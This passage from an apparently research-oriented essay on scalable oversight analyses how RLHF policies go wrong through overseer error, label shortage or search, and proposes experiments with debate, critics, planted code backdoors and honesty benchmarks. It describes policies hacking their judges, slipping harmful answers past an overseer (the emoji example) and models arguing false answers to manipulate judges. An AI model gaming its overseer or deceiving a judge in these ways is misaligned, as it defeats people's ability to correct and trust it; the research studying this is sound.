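None of these experiments varies the number of judgments the judge learned from. The AI judges were general-purpose language models that followed a prompt, and the human judges relied on what they already knew. Kenton and colleagues trained on only 20% of their mathematics problems and found that judge hacking came sooner. This reduced the number of problems the policy practised on, which is part of search, but left the judge unchanged.

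Their result still helps show what the policy learns. With less data, the policy's ability to convince the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar from one question to the next, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a few problems on which hacking works could teach a policy to hack everywhere.

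A test of estimation error would fit the same judge network separately to verdicts on, say, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 debates with known answers. The researchers would repeat each fit on several independent samples, train identical debaters against every judge for the same time, and compare the accuracy of the proposers' answers. If accuracy keeps rising with more verdicts, the debaters were exploiting gaps in the judge's training. If it levels off and every judge accepts the same misleading arguments, more verdicts of that kind won't help, and the remaining error is approximation or search error.

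The source of the debates used to train the judge also matters. Before training, critics seldom argue against correct solutions in the way they later learn to, so a judge trained on early debates would rarely have seen such arguments. Half the judges could instead learn from debates between partly trained models, using the same number of verdicts as the other half. This would separate errors caused by too few verdicts from errors caused by verdicts on the wrong kind of debate.

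With three sample sizes, three samples of each size and two sources of debates, the full experiment needs 18 training runs. Starting with best-of-n would be cheaper. In Arcadia Alignment's study, sampling the debates cost about $500 per question, while having a judge score them cost about $3. Researchers could generate the debates for 28 questions once, for about $14,000, and have all 18 judges score them for another $1,500. This would show whether extra verdicts help against mild optimization, but not whether they help against tricks that debaters discover only after long training.

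## What the split implies for research priorities

On tasks with known answers, a few training runs can show whether a better overseer, more labels or different training would improve a policy most.

### A procedure for tasks with known answers

Developers first train the policy as usual and measure how often its answers are right. They then try three changes, keeping the starting policy and the KL budget the same:

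1. They replace the overseer with the answer key, which removes approximation and estimation error together.
2. They bring back the overseer and refit it on several times as many judgments of the same kind, which targets only estimation error.
3. They change the training, for example by running it for longer or using another algorithm.

The changes interact, so developers also need to combine them. More judgments make no difference once the answer key has replaced the overseer, so only six combinations remain. The accuracies in this table are invented.

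| Overseer | Usual training | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to 10,000 judgments | 60% | 55% |
| Fitted to 80,000 judgments | 66% | 68% |
| Answer key | 72% | 84% |

Compared with the usual setup, adding only the answer key gains 12 points, adding only the extra judgments gains 6, and only training longer loses 5. All the changes together gain 24 points, and the share attributed to each change depends on the order in which they are made.

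| Order of changes | More judgments | Answer key | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments, key, training | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Judgments, training, key | 6 | 16 | 2 |
| Training, judgments, key | 13 | 16 | −5 |

The last row roughly matches the oversight split, because the split compares exact optima, which longer training approaches. It gives gaps of 16 for approximation, 13 for estimation and −5 for search. The gains from single changes are more useful for deciding what to do next. They show that more judgments are worth collecting now, and that longer training will help only after the overseer improves.

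The answer key's 12 points are an upper limit, since no real overseer will match the key. Some of the 16 points may be estimation error that 80,000 judgments didn't remove, and a third sample size would help to check this. Short runs can understate the overseer's share because models sometimes learn slowly from an accurate reward, as Razin and colleagues found. With 1,000 test problems, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, before counting differences between training runs, so the 2-point gain in the table could easily be due to chance.

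Another test needs no new training run. In *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, Ng illustrates it with a simulated helicopter whose learned controller flies worse than a human pilot. If the pilot's flight has a lower cost than the controller's, the learning algorithm has failed to minimize the cost function. Otherwise, the cost function is wrong. Developers of a language model could likewise have the overseer score expert answers alongside the policy's answers. If the expert answers score higher, training failed to find something the overseer would have rewarded. If the policy's answers score higher despite being worse, the error is in the overseer's scoring. The result is harder to interpret when the expert answers are too far from the starting policy to reach within the KL budget.

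Ng also gives an invented example of face recognition in which the correct output replaces the output of one component after another. Perfect face detection adds 5.9 points of accuracy and locating the eyes perfectly adds 4, so Ng concludes that these two components have the most room for improvement. The slides replace the components in only one order, and a different order could give different figures.

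Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, applied the idea to a real image-captioning system. Crowdworkers corrected the output of each component, and the rest of the system ran on the corrected version. Correcting the object detector improved the results by 18%, the language model by 3% and the component that ranked the captions by 27%. The designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranking.

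One correction made a caption worse. Workers removed a wrongly detected computer from the list of objects in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. The language model assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses and generated a caption about a person instead. Nushi and colleagues also point out that two components may need fixing together before the output improves, which developers can discover only by testing both fixes at once.

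### Remedies and their side effects

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists common failures of preference training with a cause and a remedy for each. For example, it recommends early stopping and a KL penalty for overoptimization, and fresh data for distribution shift. The three-way split also helps researchers anticipate side effects, since a remedy for one type of error can enlarge another.

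| Remedy | Error it mainly reduces | Error it may enlarge |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge | Approximation | Estimation, if the judge needs more labels; search, if it gives all the likely answers similar scores |
| Critic | Approximation | Search, because a second player has to learn its part; approximation, if the critic can defeat correct answers |
| More labels of the same kind | Estimation | Usually none, but they also make shared mistakes more certain |
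| Labels on the current policy's answers | Approximation and estimation due to poor coverage | Estimation, if each round has fewer labels |
| Smaller KL budget | Approximation and estimation | None, but the ideal policy gets worse |
| Early stopping | Harm from a wrong overseer, through a negative search gap | Search, if the overseer is right |
| Better exploration | Search | None by definition, but it can expose overseer errors that weak search never reached |

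The gain lost to a smaller KL budget is easy to overlook because all three gaps compare policies within the same budget and so don't include it. Developers can set the budget based on the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues propose. If they cut it from 8 nats to 4 for extra safety, the highest gain that the KL part of the bound allows falls from $4\sigma$ to about $2.8\sigma$.

Ackermann and colleagues reweight old comparisons as a cheaper substitute for new labels, but they caution that this doesn't guarantee that RLHF reaches an optimal policy.

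### When better search comes too early

In the invented results, longer training lowers accuracy from 60% to 55% with the original overseer but raises it from 72% to 84% with the answer key. A short calculation shows how the same change can help or harm. Let $s=1/\tau$ be the strength of optimization in the KL-penalized problem, and $\pi_s$ the exact solution. For a single prompt, the average true reward then changes at the rate

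$$\frac{d}{ds}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}[r]=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_s}(r,\hat r).$$

More optimization helps as long as the true and proxy rewards covary positively across the policy's current answers. They may not continue to do so as optimization moves the policy away from its starting point, even if they did there.

In the emoji example, optimization first removes the harmful answers in plain English, which the overseer scores correctly. Refusals rise from 90% to a peak of 99.8% at a penalty weight of about 0.16. By then the main alternative to refusing is the harmful answer with emoji, which scores slightly higher, so the covariance turns negative. At a penalty weight of 0.01, the policy gives the emoji answer 96% of the time.

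Liu and colleagues list the general conditions under which optimizing a proxy remains safe among the field's open problems.

Developers can estimate the covariance by checking a sample of the current policy's answers against the key. A random sample may miss the problem, since at the peak only about one answer in 480 has emoji. Checking the highest-scoring answers would find it sooner. This is a reason to test the overseer before investing in exploration guarantees, which are valuable only if the overseer's optimum is worth reaching.

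### Quantity, quality and the price of a judgment

People who accept all of this can still disagree about where research effort should go. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, a post from July 2024, Buck Shlegeris considers an AI that takes a great many actions. People could assess any one of them given long enough, but they don't have time to do that for all of them. Shlegeris thinks this case is more central than the usual picture of oversight, in which a very powerful AI takes actions that no human can understand. On this view, oversight research should aim to get better judgments for the same amount of human time.

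Much of the argument rests on Shlegeris's expectation that a lot of the risk will come from early transformative models that aren't much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would escape a review that used the project's whole budget, but quite plausible that it would escape the review each action actually gets.

More labels reduce estimation error, while more review time per label reduces approximation error by letting reviewers notice more. Suppose a project has $10 million for labels, and reviewers cost $100 an hour. If training needs a million labels, each gets six minutes of review. If it needs only 10,000, each gets ten hours. Shlegeris therefore considers it a central question how many labels large models need, and suggests that the best strategy may eventually be to buy far fewer and much more expensive ones.

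Mallen and Belrose studied this question, and their results partly support him. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a multiple-choice knowledge test after fine-tuning on ten examples, though it may already have been unusually good at such tests. At the $65 budget, putting two examples in the prompt raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy by five points, which was most of the gain from quadrupling the budget without the examples.

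*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a similar pattern for reward models. People fully verified fewer than 500,000 preference pairs, a couple of percent of the final training pool, and these pairs produced most of the improvement. Each annotation took between ten seconds and five minutes, so the result is weak evidence about labels that take ten hours.

The budget may have to cover example answers as well as judgments. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) varied the price of an example from one to ten times that of a preference label, and found that the exact division of the budget mattered less as examples became more expensive.

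Shlegeris distinguishes between producing too few labels and producing them too late, and notes that training on a model's current outputs works worse when labels arrive late. A ten-hour review could improve each judgment but make it less relevant, because training has changed the policy in the meantime.

An experiment could test the quantitative view. Researchers would plant backdoors in code and give reviewers six minutes, one hour or ten hours to find them. If the share they miss keeps falling towards zero, time is the main limit. If it levels off at 20%, paying for more of the same kind of review won't catch the remaining backdoors. Shlegeris accepts that for sufficiently subtle actions there is no distinction between "too expensive" and "impossible".

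### Protocols, judges or limits first

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) separates three difficulties with oversight: it can be noisy, systematically wrong or expensive. Anthropic considers the hardest case to be a systematic error that the model is capable enough to learn and exploit. Longer reviews may not help if the reviewers keep making the same mistake, which is the main reason to give new oversight protocols the highest priority.

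Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes a related argument from OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments. The student models gained little on reward modelling, which he takes as some evidence that ordinary RLHF won't scale once people become the weak supervisors, though he acknowledges that people differ from small models. He favours training AI systems to help people evaluate.

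The results so far are mixed. Training a model to criticize code made it better at finding planted bugs, and Leike estimates that matching the improvement would take roughly 30 times more pretraining compute. People who used the critic judged code more accurately on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In another experiment, a model was trained to write solutions that a small verifier could check. People with 45 seconds per problem became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions, whereas they became less accurate when the model was trained only for correctness. However, the checkable model solved fewer problems than it could have. In one set of runs, debate closed about 45% of the gap to training on an answer key, without any change to the judge's weights.

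Supporters of protocols should compare them with unaided review at equal cost. One group of reviewers would get a critic or a debate, and another would get extra time that costs the same. If the unaided group did as well, even on flaws that reviewers usually miss, the case for protocols would be much weaker.

Improving the judge should arguably come first, because a protocol can deliver the right argument and still fail. In one of Elasky and colleagues' debates, a program gave the right result for every positive input but failed at zero, and the critic said so. The judge then wrote a table of checks that included a nonexistent special case for zero in the code, and confidently rejected the objection. They recommend testing their two conditions on a small labelled sample before using debate on a new kind of task: the critic must outperform the judge, and the judge must verify the critic's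 claims. If either check fails, they expect more rounds of debate to help little.

That position would lose support if training succeeded with judges that fail the audit. Researchers could train identical proposers and critics against a judge that fails and against one that passes, then compare the proposers' accuracy. Similar accuracy would mean the judge's checking matters less in training than it appears to in single debates.

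Others would limit optimization first. Maier and colleagues take this view because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports it with a theoretical model in which a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. In the same model, an agent with tightly constrained capabilities can still use a proxy to do better than the status quo. This second result guarantees only that at least one proxy of each size allows this, so it doesn't show how tightly to constrain an agent with a particular reward model.

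*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) replies by treating divergence between proxy and target as a possibility to measure rather than an inevitable result of stronger optimization. Researchers could test this dispute by predicting where true reward will start to fall, using a labelled sample and the size of the reward model's training set, and then training past that point. If the predictions held on new tasks and larger models, developers could replace a general limit with a specific one. If true reward often fell earlier than predicted, the case for a wide safety margin would be stronger.

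### Tasks without an answer key

The procedure depends on knowing the right answers, but oversight matters most where nobody has them. Leike describes four substitutes for known answers. Developers can observe outcomes, for example by running a program. They can pay experts for better labels than the overseer's. They can plant flaws in answers, so they know which version is worse even if they don't know how good the original was. They can also train a model to introduce subtle, severe flaws automatically.

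Neither experiments nor experts can settle every case. It would be wrong to run an agent's plan just to see whether it injures someone, and eventually no expert will be good enough. *Empirical Progress on Debate* gives a reason to use experts anyway: if a protocol can raise non-experts to expert level, it might also raise experts above their own level. That is an extrapolation, and it's weakest for mistakes that experts and non-experts share.

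A stronger judge that plays no part in training can replace the experts, as a 70-billion-parameter reward model did in Aouad and colleagues' study. In the six-run procedure, the judge's verdicts would replace the answer key as both the reward and the measure of success, ideally with a separate judge for each role. The results would show how far the overseer falls short of the stronger judge, but the test would not detect errors that both make, such as overrating long answers.

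Planted flaws can reveal some of what reviewers miss. If reviewers find 60% of the planted flaws and 12 natural ones, and both kinds are equally easy to find, then there are about 20 natural flaws in total and eight remain. But natural flaws may well be harder to notice, and Leike warns that making planted ones realistic is difficult. His bug-finding critic was also tested on the same kind of flaws it was trained on, which probably inflated its measured performance.

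Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose a way to compare protocols by the incentives they create. They have a model argue for the true answer and, in a separate run, for a false one. If $p_\top$ and $p_\bot$ are the probabilities that the judge gives to the answer the model defends in each case, the agent score difference is

$$\mathrm{ASD}=\log p_\top-\log p_\bot.$$

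If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the agent score difference is about 0.29 (ln 0.8 − ln 0.6). This measure avoids a problem with judge accuracy, which is that a judge who believes everything will usually be right if the model is usually truthful, even though such a judge provides no oversight. The agent score difference for that judge is zero, because the model scores the same whether it lies or tells the truth.

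The demonstration used 100 school mathematics problems, five agent setups (some with a calculator) and GPT-4o-mini as the only judge. For these results the paper switched to a scoring rule under which the difference equals $2(p_\top-p_\bot)$ and can't exceed 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge decides without hearing the model | 1.24 |
| Judge hears one argument | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
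| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Debate rewarded honesty most, but its lead over a judge who heard nothing was modest. Consultancy did far worse than either. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues say this is because talking with the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate. They call for more questions and judges, and for measuring the worst case as well as the average, since a single dangerous program that gets through could cause a disaster.

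In the oversight split, the benchmark mostly concerns approximation error. It tests whether the judge's incentives favour the truth, not whether training would find the honest policy, and no one fits the judge to a sample of verdicts. It also relies on current models to imitate dishonest ones convincingly when told to. The calculation still requires knowing which answer is better, but researchers could ensure this by planting flaws in a copy of an answer. A model would then defend the original in one run and the flawed copy in another.

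Results from mathematics and code depend heavily on small, checkable claims, so they may not carry over to open-ended work. In Elasky and colleagues' successful debates, the critic often supplied a specific input on which a program failed, and the judge could trace it. A critic of a research proposal may have no equivalent to offer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about reward models that score each step of a solution. They do well in mathematics, where steps have verifiable answers, but open-ended agent work often lacks such answers. It's therefore too early to rank these models against debate for agents in real use.

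Even mathematics can be a poor test. In pilot debates, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached the right final answer through nonsensical steps, including on olympiad problems only a few months old, so a critic could refute a step without refuting the answer. They suggest grading solutions against a rubric, so that each item is a claim the judge can check, and then moving to long coding tasks and scientific proposals.

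Researchers could also test how well planted flaws and a stronger judge substitute for an answer key. They would take tasks that have a key, hide it, and use the substitutes to decide whether to improve the overseer, the labels or the training. They would then check that decision against the key. If the substitutes led to good decisions on programming but poor ones on rubric-graded proofs, developers would have a reason not to rely on them for research proposals.
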